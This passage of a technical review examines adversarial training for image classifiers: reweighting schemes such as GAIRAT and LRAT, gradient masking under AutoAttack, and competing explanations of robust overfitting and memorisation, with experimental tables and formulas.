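GAIRAT is 9.5 points more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD but 10.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues used fairly mild weights in this experiment. They set $\lambda$ to 3, which gives the images that are easiest to attack about 56 times the weight of those that are hardest to attack, compared with about 22,000 times at $\lambda = 0$.

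The SPSA results suggest gradient masking in GAIRAT and MAIL. SPSA estimates gradients that PGD computes exactly, so it should be the weaker attack, as it is against plain adversarial training. But it is stronger than PGD by 14.6 points against GAIRAT and 5.9 points against MAIL. MMA does not show this pattern, and its collapse under AutoAttack seems to have another cause. Kanai and colleagues attribute it to unusually large gradients, which make the model vulnerable to most of the attacks in AutoAttack except Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients.

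GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA also fell about 4 to 10 points behind plain adversarial training under AutoAttack on a wide network and on SVHN and CIFAR-100. MART was 1.5 points worse on the wide network, 1.3 points better on SVHN and nearly level on CIFAR-100. It may have avoided the larger deficits because it doesn't apply its weights to cross-entropy.

MAIL did much worse in the tests by Kanai and colleagues than in those by Wang, Liu and colleagues, where MAIL-AT was less than a point behind plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. The two teams may have used different weights. Kanai and colleagues give $\beta$ as 0.5, while the original value is −0.5, though this could just be a different sign convention in the code. In the original tests, MAIL-TRADES did gain robustness under AutoAttack, so the failures are clearest for schemes that put weights directly on cross-entropy.

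### Shrinking the margins of easy images

Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the logit margin, which is the gap between the raw score for the true class and the highest score for any other class. An attacker has to close this gap. If no change within the budget can lower the true class's score by more than 1 or raise any other score by more than 1, an image with a margin above 2 is safe from every attack. More generally, let $L_y$ be a limit on how fast the true class's score can change as the pixels change, and $L_{\max}$ the largest such limit for any class. An image is then certain to be safe if

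$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y} z_k(x)\ \ge\ (L_y+L_{\max})\,\epsilon$$

Researchers plotted the margins of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after a PGD attack. With plain adversarial training, the histogram had two peaks, one for easy images with wide margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. With GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA, it had a single, sharper peak near zero. These methods narrowed the margins of the easy images without widening those of the hard ones, so an attacker could succeed on images that had been safe with plain adversarial training.

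At the end of training, the average margin was 3.66 for plain adversarial training, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL, which fits this account well. MART's was 3.46, barely lower than the baseline, so the account explains MART less well. The two peaks also don't always appear. On SVHN, plain adversarial training had two at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200.

Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would shrink every margin tenfold without making the model less robust, so small margins alone don't prove that a model is weak. Kanai and colleagues therefore also used gradients to estimate how fast the scores change around each image, and counted the images whose margins were too small to guarantee safety. Most of the methods that favour hard images left more such images than plain adversarial training did, and the methods with the largest share of such images in the test set had low accuracy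 under AutoAttack. These counts are estimates, because the gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of each image.

The same measurements help explain why PGD missed the weakness. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of any method, even though their raw scores remained sensitive to the pixels. When scores are close together, as in the example with 1.0 and 0.9, the cross-entropy gradient combines contributions from many wrong classes, which can partly cancel out.

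But why would extra weight fail to widen the margins of hard images? Kanai and colleagues studied a simplified model in which training directly adjusts the scores of a single image, all of which start at zero. With $K$ classes, a fixed weight $w$ and a long training time $t$, cross-entropy produces a margin of roughly

$$\log\big(Kwt+1-(K-1)\log(K-1)\big)$$

Because of the logarithm, extra weight has little effect. GAIRAT's formula gave the most attackable image in the earlier batch of eight a weight of 3.2, which adds only about 1.2 to the margin compared with a weight of one. A very low weight lowers the margin by much more. The scores in this model depend only on the product $wt$, so an image with a weight of 0.0001 needs 10,000 times as long to reach the same margin as an image with a weight of one.

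A real network is more complicated because all images share its parameters and GAIRAT's guarded images gain some margin during the burn-in period. Updates that favour hard images could still gradually remove that margin. Kanai and colleagues concluded that hard images need a different loss, not just a larger weight, and proposed a one-vs-the-rest loss for them.

The results for another method in their comparison suggest that low weights on easy images do most of the harm. Entropy-weighted adversarial training, by Kim and colleagues (2021), gives more weight to images on which the model's prediction is uncertain, but it adds this weight to a base weight of one, so no image ends up with less than half the average weight. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.2%, practically the same as the 48.0% for plain adversarial training.

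### Is an image safe from every attack?

GAIRAT is based on the idea that training can largely ignore an image that withstands PGD. Gao and colleagues object that an image may be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. They found that GAIRAT gave weights below 0.2 to about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images. They also found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W.

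Part of that difference comes from how they measured vulnerability. For PGD they used the probability of the true class after the attack, and for C&W they used the probability margin between the true class and its closest rival. These measures can rank the same attacked images differently. Suppose one image has a probability of 0.30 for the true class and 0.15 for the closest rival, while another has 0.40 and 0.55. The first is more vulnerable by the PGD measure, and the second is more vulnerable by the C&W measure. So the comparison probably overstates the difference due to the attacks themselves.

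Their alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks every image with both PGD and C&W. Each attacked version gets its own weight

$$\omega = 2\sqrt{1-V}$$

where $V$ is the measure of vulnerability for that attack and a lower value means a more vulnerable image. If an image's two weights add up to less than 0.1, LRAT makes up the difference by also training on the image without an attack. This floor keeps any image from dropping out of training.

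Gao and colleagues describe this as reweighting the versions of each image, not reweighting across images, but the formula still mildly favours vulnerable images. A PGD version with a true-class probability of 0.2 gets 2.8 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and also tried the parts of the method separately:

| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered images | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
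|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| LRAT's weights, PGD only | 80.21 | 52.66 | 49.20 | 47.72 |
| LRAT's weights, C&W only | 79.55 | 50.57 | 51.13 | 47.81 |
| LRAT's weights, both attacks | 82.40 | 53.52 | 50.71 | 47.80 |
| Full LRAT, with the floor | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

LRAT beats plain adversarial training under PGD and C&W, but it trained on both of those attacks. Under AutoAttack, the only attack in the table that LRAT had not trained on, the two methods are nearly equal, at 48.60% and 48.57%. They are also nearly equal on a wide network (46.13% for LRAT and 46.21% for plain training) and on SVHN (47.65% and 47.84%). LRAT therefore avoids GAIRAT's collapse but does not improve on equal weights against an attack it had not trained on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement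 under AutoAttack is minor.

These results also bear on the advice to train on every known attack. Adding C&W to PGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.72% to 47.80%. The floor raised it by 0.8 points, or by 1.1 when it used the PGD version of the image instead of the unaltered one. It is not obvious why the floor has such a large effect, since by the published formula it applies only when the model remains more than 99.7% sure of the true class under both attacks, which should be rare.

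### Two kinds of overfitting

Two kinds of overfitting are easy to confuse because both make a model look more robust than it is. A model that overfits to its training examples withstands an attack on those images but not the same attack on new ones. Robust overfitting is a failure of this kind. A model that overfits to the training attack withstands that attack but not a different one with the same budget, even on the same images. Researchers have to test on new images to detect the first kind and with a different attack to detect the second, changing only one at a time.

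The evidence against GAIRAT mainly shows overfitting to the attack. In Kanai and colleagues' results, its accuracy on the same test images is 62.0% under PGD and 40.0% under C&W. The narrow margins were already present on the training images, so the weakness did not arise from a failure to generalise to new ones. (Weighting is not the only possible cause of such a gap, since low-quality training data can also inflate robustness under PGD.)

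Some specialisation to the training attack is normal. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on PGD and one trained only on C&W each did about two points better than the other under the attack it was trained on. GAIRAT's gap is about ten times as large and comes with signs of gradient masking, which suggests that the model learned to obstruct PGD's search more than to resist changes to the image.

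This weakens the earlier evidence that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting, because Zhang and colleagues measured both training and test error with PGD. If PGD misses many harmful changes, a small gap between the two errors is weak evidence that the model's real robustness carries over to new images.

Gao and colleagues' TRADES experiments allow a better check because they include AutoAttack results from two points in training. Between epochs 60 and 100, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.35 points without weights (from 48.15% to 47.80%) and by 2.05 points with GAIRAT's weights (from 35.29% to 33.24%), so the weights may have made robust overfitting worse. But the 2.05-point drop is less than a tenth of the weighted model's gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, which was 25.6 points at epoch 60.

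## Which training examples cause robust overfitting?

Researchers disagree about which training images cause robust overfitting. When they proposed GAIRAT, Zhang and colleagues blamed the growing number of guarded images. Liu and colleagues blame hard images, which the model fits late in training. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) blame images that have a small loss even under a strong attack. The last two explanations seem to contradict each other, since a small loss usually means an image is easy.

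### Training on easy or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by average loss under attack and made three class-balanced training sets of 10,000 images each. One held the 1,000 easiest images of each class, one held the 1,000 hardest of each class, and one was a random selection. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set for 200 epochs, using PGD with a budget of 8/255, and tested it on the whole test set.

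The model trained on random images overfitted in the usual way, but the robust test accuracy of the model trained on the easiest images never declined. The model trained on the hardest images did not become robust, and it overfitted more severely than the one trained on random images. Liu and colleagues checked that poor optimisation was not the cause, and they found the same pattern on other datasets and with other perturbation budgets. Larger budgets made the overfitting worse.

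There is a simpler explanation for the failure on hard images. The easiest images of a class look much alike, while the hardest are much more varied. A model that has seen only unusual cats may do badly on ordinary ones, whether or not it overfits. But when Liu and colleagues trained without an attack, models that saw only hard images still reached reasonable test accuracy, so the mismatch can't be the whole story. (The comparison is a little loose because they ranked the images separately for each kind of training, so the two "hardest" sets contain different images.)

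Another experiment used increasingly large training sets, starting with the easiest images and adding harder ones. The extra images improved robustness, but only if training stopped early. So hard images can be useful for part of training, which is evidence against the idea that they are simply bad data.

### What the model fits late in training

Normal adversarial training uses every image, so Liu and colleagues also followed a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. They divided the 50,000 images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss of several groups. Early in training, loss fell much faster in the easiest group than in the others. Later, it fell fastest in the hardest group and in a moderately hard one (30% to 40% of the way from hardest to easiest), while robust test error rose.

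They saw a similar shift in the network's last layer before the class scores. Earlier work had linked strong activations in this layer to features that survive an attack. At first, the easy images produced much larger activations than the hard ones, but the hard images narrowed the gap late in training.

Lee and colleagues found the same timing when they measured hardness by accumulated errors. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and to fall quickly on the test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images hardly changed. Both the rise and the fall were steeper with a larger budget. In a model trained without attacks, test accuracy fell only slightly after the cut.

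These curves would look much the same even if hard images were harmless. By the time the learning rate is cut, the model already fits the easy images well, so their loss has little room to fall and almost any further progress on the training set has to come from harder images. To find out whether fitting those harder images causes the decline, researchers have to remove them from the training set and see whether the decline still occurs.

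### Low-quality images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) did this in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They measured the quality of an image by its learning stability, which is the share of training epochs in which the model classifies the attacked image correctly:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t\in\{1,\dots,T\}: f_t(x+\delta)=y\}\big|$$

Here $f_t$ is the model at epoch $t$ and $T$ is the number of epochs. An image that the model gets right in 150 of 200 epochs has a stability of 0.75. The scores varied a lot between training runs, but the ranking of the images was consistent across random starts, training methods and network types. Dong and colleagues combined the rankings from several runs. Many of the images with the lowest scores seemed ambiguous, but they concluded that wrong labels were not the whole explanation.

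They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into a high-quality half and a low-quality half, each with the same number of images per class, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. The model trained on the high-quality half became quite robust and barely overfitted. Its accuracy under PGD was close to its accuracy under stronger attacks, and adversarial training reduced its accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. The model trained on the low-quality half did much worse on all these measures. When they trained without attacks, however, the low-quality half gave better accuracy on unaltered images than the high-quality half. The low-quality images therefore seem to be valuable in ordinary training but harmful in adversarial training.

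One study tested how much of the data was harmful by removing increasing shares of the lowest-quality images and training from scratch each time. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared after removing about 30% of the images with PGD training, or about 50% with TRADES. Removing images at random usually left the overfitting in place at every training set size, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

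Removing low-quality images barely changed peak robust accuracy, though. With PGD training, Dong and colleagues could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and lose less than one percentage point of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. Discarding only the lowest-quality images sometimes raised the peak slightly. Low-quality images therefore add little to peak robust accuracy and mainly affect robust accuracy after the peak.

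When Dong and colleagues removed low-quality images from the training data, the overfitting went away, so late fitting does seem to cause it. Their measure of quality would be a serious problem if the evidence were only a correlation, because it partly depends on when the model fits an image. If a model gets an image wrong for the first 100 epochs and right for the next 100, the image's stability is only 0.5, so images fitted late tend to count as low-quality. Since overfitting also happens late, removing these images was bound to remove much of the late fitting. The measure doesn't explain why the model fits these images late.

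Removing low-quality images also made PGD a less misleading test. It markedly narrowed the gap between accuracy under ten-step PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, while removing the same number of random images did not. Dong and colleagues suspect that low-quality images lie so close to the decision boundary that the regions an attacker can reach from images of different classes overlap. Fitting these images would then distort the loss surface that PGD climbs. They think PGD overstates the robustness of GAIRAT and MART because both methods emphasise these images.

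The accuracy trade-off here is the gap in accuracy on unaltered test images between a model trained with attacks and one trained without them on the same images. Removing low-quality images shrank this gap. When only the best 10% of the data remained, the gap had nearly vanished on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the model trained with PGD was slightly more accurate than the one trained without attacks. However, both models lose accuracy when so much of the data is removed.

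### Removing the hardest images

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a wide network, WRN-28-10. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adjusts its random starting points as it runs.

| CIFAR-10 training images removed | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

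Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.49 points. Removing the easiest fifth lowered robust accuracy by 2.09 points, which fits poorly with the view that training suffers from too much easy data.

When Lee and colleagues removed between 0% and 35% of the training examples, hardest first, robust accuracy improved until about 20% were gone and then started to fall. The best amount also depended on the attack budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points with a budget of 8 and by 0.68 with a budget of 4, but lowered it by 0.34 with a budget of 2. Evidently, the model can learn something useful from some images only when the attack is weaker.

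These gains are at the best checkpoint, and the benefit was larger at the end of training. In separate runs, removing the hardest 5,000 images raised final robust accuracy from 46.07% to 48.81%, a gain of 2.74 points. This is still well below the 51.80% that the model trained on all the images reached at its best checkpoint in the main experiment. Removing a tenth of the data therefore reduced robust overfitting but did not eliminate it, which is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that about 30% had to be removed to eliminate it.

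The same experiments support the claim that hard images make PGD misleading. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images, accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 51.80% to 52.56%. Testing with PGD alone would not have shown this gain, because accuracy under PGD fell slightly, from 56.44% to 56.18%.

There is a problem with these results, however. Lee and colleagues chose the hardest images from the whole dataset without balancing the classes, and some classes contain far more hard images than others. Birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs are harder than vehicles and horses. Removing the hardest images therefore also changes how often the model sees each class. To check whether this mattered, they used TRADES and removed the hardest 5,000 images either from the whole dataset or as 500 from each class. They repeated the test with four measures of hardness:

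| Measure of hardness | Robust accuracy, unbalanced removal (%) | Robust accuracy, 500 per class removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 54.25 | 53.97 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 54.45 | 54.01 |
| Error-vector norm | 54.28 | 54.07 |
| Accumulated errors | 54.64 | 54.22 |

The consistency score estimates how often a model classifies an image correctly after training on other images but not that one. The model trained on all the images had a robust accuracy of 54.08%. With balanced removal, robust accuracy stayed within 0.15 points of that figure for every measure. The improvement seems to depend on removing more images from the hard classes.

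Lee and colleagues argue that balancing the classes is the mistake. If cats are harder than ships, taking 500 of each removes harmless ships and leaves harmful cats. They may be right, but training on fewer cats may also help by making the model less likely to predict "cat" for an ambiguous animal. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. This doesn't affect the evidence that hard images cause the late decline, because Liu and colleagues balanced their sets and Dong and colleagues balanced their halves. The evidence that removing hard images raises *peak* robustness is much weaker.

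### The case against small-loss images

Yu and colleagues started from the fact that robust overfitting depends on the strength of the attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attack budgets from 0 to 10 and tested each model at the budget it had trained on. Robust accuracy declined late in training only with large budgets. They then found that nearly all the training images had small losses under a weak attack, while under a strong attack some had small losses and others had large ones.

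This suggested two experiments, both with a budget of 8. If images with large losses caused the overfitting, removing them should make strong-attack training behave like weak-attack training. Yu and colleagues started removing them around epoch 100, since removing them earlier would have made training unstable, but the model still overfitted. They then removed images with small losses instead, beginning at the start of training, and the overfitting disappeared. They got similar results on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with a wide network, and with a different measure of attack size.

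One explanation for robust overfitting is that, as the model becomes more robust, the PGD attack no longer produces challenging versions of some images. Training on these easy versions doesn't make the model more robust, and once their loss is low enough, it makes the model worse.

A further experiment by Yu and colleagues complicates this explanation. They divided the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards, which they call transformed. When they tested the two groups separately, they found that the transformed images caused most of the overfitting. If the overfitting came from attacks that had become too weak, one would expect the images that had been easy all along to do at least as much harm.

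### Keeping the loss from getting too small

Removing small-loss images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues designed a method that keeps them. Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) trains as usual on images whose loss is above a threshold and takes steps to raise the loss of those below it. The threshold is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 on CIFAR-100.

These thresholds are so high that "small loss" in MLCAT covers far more than the easy images. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means the model gives the true class a probability of 22%, so an image can count as "small-loss" even if the model misclassifies it. On CIFAR-100, a loss of 4.0 means a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

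Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the loss. The simpler one, loss scaling, multiplies any loss $\ell$ below 1.5 by $1.5/\ell$, which raises it to 1.5. The multiplier acts as a weight, and it is largest for the easiest images. An image with a true-class probability of 0.9 after the attack has a loss of 0.105, so its weight is about 14 and its gradient factor $1-p$ grows from 0.1 to 1.42. An image with a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, so it is not scaled and keeps its factor of 0.8. Scaling therefore raises the easier image's influence from one-eighth of the harder image's to nearly twice as much.

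The other way is to perturb the model's weights (its parameters, not the weights on images). For each batch, it runs as follows:

1. Attack the images with PGD and find those with a loss below the threshold.
2. Compute the small change to the model's parameters that would most increase the loss on those images.
3. Apply that change temporarily and compute the small-loss images' losses with the altered model.
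4. Use these higher losses, together with the ordinary losses of the other images, to update the model.

The model then can't settle into a solution that fits these images only at one exact setting of its parameters. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues obtained these results:

| Robust accuracy (%) | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
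| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

With loss scaling, the model is almost 20 points worse than plain adversarial training at the best checkpoint under AutoAttack, even though robust overfitting appears to be eliminated under PGD. Yu and colleagues expected this because Hitaj and colleagues had shown that scaling losses can leave a model vulnerable to attacks on rescaled scores. They included loss scaling only to test their account of overfitting. The model's small decline is weak evidence for that account, since a model that starts from 28% robust accuracy has less to lose. The experiment does show that putting large weights on cross-entropy can produce false robustness even when easy images get the larger weights, rather than hard ones as in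 GAIRAT.

Weight perturbation works much better. It raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.71 points and almost eliminated the decline late in training, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. On a wide network, the best accuracy rose from 52.13% to 54.65%.

However, most of this gain may come from perturbing the weights rather than from singling out small-loss images. Adversarial weight perturbation, an earlier method, also alters the parameters, but to raise the loss on the whole batch. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.94% at the best checkpoint and 49.69% at the end of training. Weight perturbation without selecting small-loss images thus accounts for about 2 of the 2.7 points and nearly all of the reduction in overfitting. The removal experiments are better evidence than MLCAT's results about which images matter.

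### Can the explanations be reconciled?

Much of the disagreement comes from when each group measures difficulty. Yu and colleagues use an image's loss at one moment, while Liu and colleagues average it over the whole run. Suppose the model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.15 under attack for the first 100 epochs and 0.6 for the next 100, so its loss falls from 1.90 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues would blame this image for robust overfitting because its loss is small at epoch 150. Liu and colleagues would also blame it, but as a hard image, because its average loss is about 1.2, compared with 0.22 for an image that stays at a probability of 0.8 throughout.

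The result on transformed images fits this reading well, because these are by definition images that the model fitted late. The comparison between weak and strong attacks fits it too. Under a weak attack, almost every image has a small loss and the model doesn't overfit, so a small loss can't be harmful in itself. The harm seems to come from forcing the loss down on images where a strong attack had kept it high.

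It also explains why removing small-loss images works so well. Training in that experiment stops using an image once its loss falls below the threshold, so the loss never falls far below it, which keeps the model from fitting any image too closely, whether hard or easy. The same explanation makes sense of MLCAT's treatment of large losses and of Liu and colleagues' finding that hard images help if training stops early. The model can learn from a hard image while the image's loss is still large, and is harmed only when it goes on to fit the image closely.

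If hard images cause robust overfitting, removing images with large losses at epoch 100 should have prevented it. It didn't, probably because a large loss at a single epoch identifies too few of the relevant images. An image with a moderate loss at epoch 100 would stay in the training set, and the model could later fit it closely. Liu and colleagues saw the loss fall quickly among moderately hard images as well as the hardest, and Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of the data to stop the overfitting. The harmful images therefore probably span a wide range of difficulty and aren't just a few outliers. But Yu and colleagues did not report how many of their transformed images were hard by a measure taken over the whole run, so these experiments don't establish that the two groups are largely the same.

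The jump in guarded images at the learning-rate cut, which motivated GAIRAT, also fits this explanation. Many of the newly guarded images must have been vulnerable until then, so they were probably much the same images that Yu and colleagues call transformed. If this explanation is right, GAIRAT's extra weight on vulnerable images would speed up the fitting that causes robust overfitting.

GAIRAT's failure under stronger attacks isn't strong evidence that fitting hard images is harmful, although Liu and colleagues treat it as confirmation. Kanai and colleagues traced that failure to the narrow margins of easy images, which could make a model vulnerable even if fitting hard images were harmless.

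### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose an explanation of what the model loses when it fits hard images. They argue that adversarial training first teaches the model to use cross-class features, which are features that several classes share, and later teaches it to neglect them. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels. Wheels don't help the model tell a car from a truck, but they do help it tell a car from a frog, which can be valuable when an attacker has obscured the other evidence.

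This happens because the training data labels an image as 100% car and 0% truck, so any score that the wheels add to "truck" raises the loss. The effect is small early in training. Suppose all ten classes have a score of 0, so the loss on a picture of a car is 2.30. A wheel feature that adds 1 to both "car" and "truck" lowers the loss by 0.70, and a feature that adds 1 to "car" alone lowers it by 0.84. Now suppose the model has reached a score of 5 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for the rest. The shared feature lowers the loss by only 0.02, while the feature specific to cars lowers it by 0.21. Reducing the training loss further at this point therefore favors shifting weight to features that belong to one class.

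To measure how much the model relies on features shared between classes, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to each class score. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and compared the averages for every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is high when two classes use the same features in the same proportions. They then added up the positive similarities to get a single score.

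A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its score for using shared features rose between epoch 70 and epoch 108, when the model was most robust, and was much lower by the end, when the model had overfitted. The best checkpoint also used more shared features than the last one with other datasets, network types and kinds of attack. When the model learned from another model's softer probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels, the score and robust accuracy hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints.

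They also looked at images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last checkpoint did not. For a picture of a car, the best checkpoint relied on most of the vehicle, including the wheels, while the last one relied on the curved roof. A few pictures can only illustrate the idea, since they could have been chosen to fit it.

The main weakness of this account is that its evidence is only correlational. Many things change in a network between its best checkpoint and its last, and a decline in shared features could be a side effect of overfitting. The account would be more convincing if someone forced a model to keep its shared features, changed nothing else, and found that it no longer overfitted. Training on softer probabilities comes close to this test, but it also makes the labels easier to fit.

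Wei and colleagues also don't say which training images make the model rely less on shared features. Hard images are an obvious candidate. If a photograph of a car looks a lot like a truck, the model can reduce its loss on that photograph only by giving less weight to what cars and trucks have in common. This explanation would link their account to the evidence on hard images. One could test it by training without the hardest 30% of the images and checking whether the model still relies on shared features.

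## Are hard examples learned or only memorised?

A model that fits hard images late in training becomes less robust on new images. If it were learning something useful from the hard images, we would expect it to become more robust. It may instead be memorising them, fitting their labels in a way that doesn't carry over to new images. Giving a hard image extra weight makes sense only if the model can learn from it.

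### Two tests for memorisation

One test trains a model on images with random labels. The labels are unrelated to the images, so the model can fit them only by memorising them. The test shows whether a model can memorise, but not whether it does so when the labels are real.

The other test compares a model's accuracy on an image when the image is in the training set and when it is left out. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of image $i$ as

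$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=p_{\text{in}}(i)-p_{\text{out}}(i)$$

where $p_{\text{in}}(i)$ is the probability that a model classifies the image correctly after training on the full training set, and $p_{\text{out}}(i)$ is the same probability when that one image is left out. If 95 of 100 models trained with an image classify it correctly, but only 10 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.85. A high score means that the model couldn't have worked out the label from the other images. It doesn't mean that fitting the image is useless, because doing so may help on similar new images.

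The memorisation score, averaged over images and possible training sets, equals the gap between training and test accuracy. The same holds for robust accuracy if an image counts as correct only when it withstands the attack. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 that reached 85% robust accuracy on training images and 22% on test images, so the average robust memorisation score must be about 0.63. The hardest tenth of the images could contribute at most 0.1 to that average, so most of the memorisation in this sense must come from other images.

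### Can a model fit random labels under attack?

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained a wide network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. With true labels, both plain adversarial training and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, plain adversarial training failed to converge, while TRADES still reached nearly 100%. The results were similar for other datasets, types of network and types of attack. Common remedies for overfitting, such as data augmentation and weight decay, did little to stop TRADES from memorising random labels.

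The network therefore has enough capacity to fit attacked images even when there is nothing general to learn from their labels. This counts against GAIRAT's premise that capacity is too limited to fit every image. It also means plain adversarial training must fail for some other reason.

The difference lies in the loss. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde{x}$, TRADES minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

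with $\beta=6$ in these experiments. The label appears only in the first term, which uses the unaltered image. During the first 25 epochs, accuracy on unaltered training images began to rise while robust accuracy did not. The network was memorising the labels of the unaltered images first, and only later extending them to the attacked versions. Plain adversarial training has no such easy first stage, because it applies the label directly to the attacked image.

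Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that this makes its gradients unstable. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the unaltered image, $\mathcal{J}$ the loss on the attacked one, and $K$ a limit on how fast the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ changes as the pixels change. For any two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they proved that

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

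As the two settings get closer, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero but $2\epsilon K$ doesn't. The bound therefore allows a tiny update to change the gradient abruptly, for instance because the attacker switches to a different change to the image, but it doesn't show that this happens. To check, the researchers moved the parameters slightly in a random direction. The gradient of plain adversarial training changed abruptly, while that of TRADES changed more smoothly.

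Their best evidence is an experiment in which they began plain adversarial training with the loss on unaltered images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones. The model then fitted the random labels, which it had not done when they changed the network, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the attack budget. So plain adversarial training can memorise random labels, but it has trouble doing so when it uses the loss on attacked images from the start. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) cites earlier work in which adversarial training did not memorise wrong labels. The random-label results suggest that whether it memorises them depends on the training algorithm.

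### Labels that are too certain

Random labels are an extreme case, but Yinpeng Dong and colleagues think something similar happens with real ones. Training usually uses one-hot labels, which assign all the probability to a single class. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a cat but lies close to the model's boundary between cats and dogs. An attacker can then alter it so that the model ought to be unsure, but the model is still trained to be certain that it shows a cat. Dong and colleagues call such labels "noisy" for adversarial training, even though the dataset's labels are correct. They think robust overfitting begins when the model memorises these overconfident labels.

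They offer two pieces of evidence. Like Yu and colleagues, they found no robust overfitting with small perturbation budgets, for which one-hot labels should be more suitable. They also found that two networks trained independently from different random starts ranked the training images by adversarial loss in a similar order. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.85, meaning the networks agreed on the order of roughly 92% of all pairs of images. But a rare image with a suitable label would also be hard for both networks, so the agreement doesn't show that the labels are at fault.

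In one experiment, penalising predictions that strayed from a running average of the model's earlier ones reduced a ResNet-18's late-training drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.90 points to 0.97. This suggests that overconfident fitting is harmful, but the penalty applied to every image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the hard ones.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that models suddenly become highly confident on certain attacked training images just as robust overfitting begins. The timing fits the account but doesn't show which change causes the other.

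### What happens when the hardest images are left out?

Lee and colleagues applied the second test to groups of real images. They took the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the most accumulated errors, trained one model on all 50,000 images and another on the remaining 45,000, and tested both on those 5,000. The model that had trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, while the other scored 0%. A model trained without the 5,000 easiest images still had substantial robust accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them.

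The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because these images were chosen because models kept getting them wrong. If a model often fails on an image while training on it, a model that has never seen the image will probably fail too.

The model trained on all the images had a final robust accuracy of 50.25% on the test set under PGD, so it failed on about half of all new images. It would probably have failed on about 25,000 of the 50,000 training images too if it hadn't trained on them. The 5,000 hard images are the hardest of that group, so without training on them we would expect a score near zero from the selection alone, even if they differed from the rest only in degree. Selection doesn't explain the near-perfect score after training in the same way, but adversarial training can eventually fit almost every image, so that score doesn't set hard images apart either.

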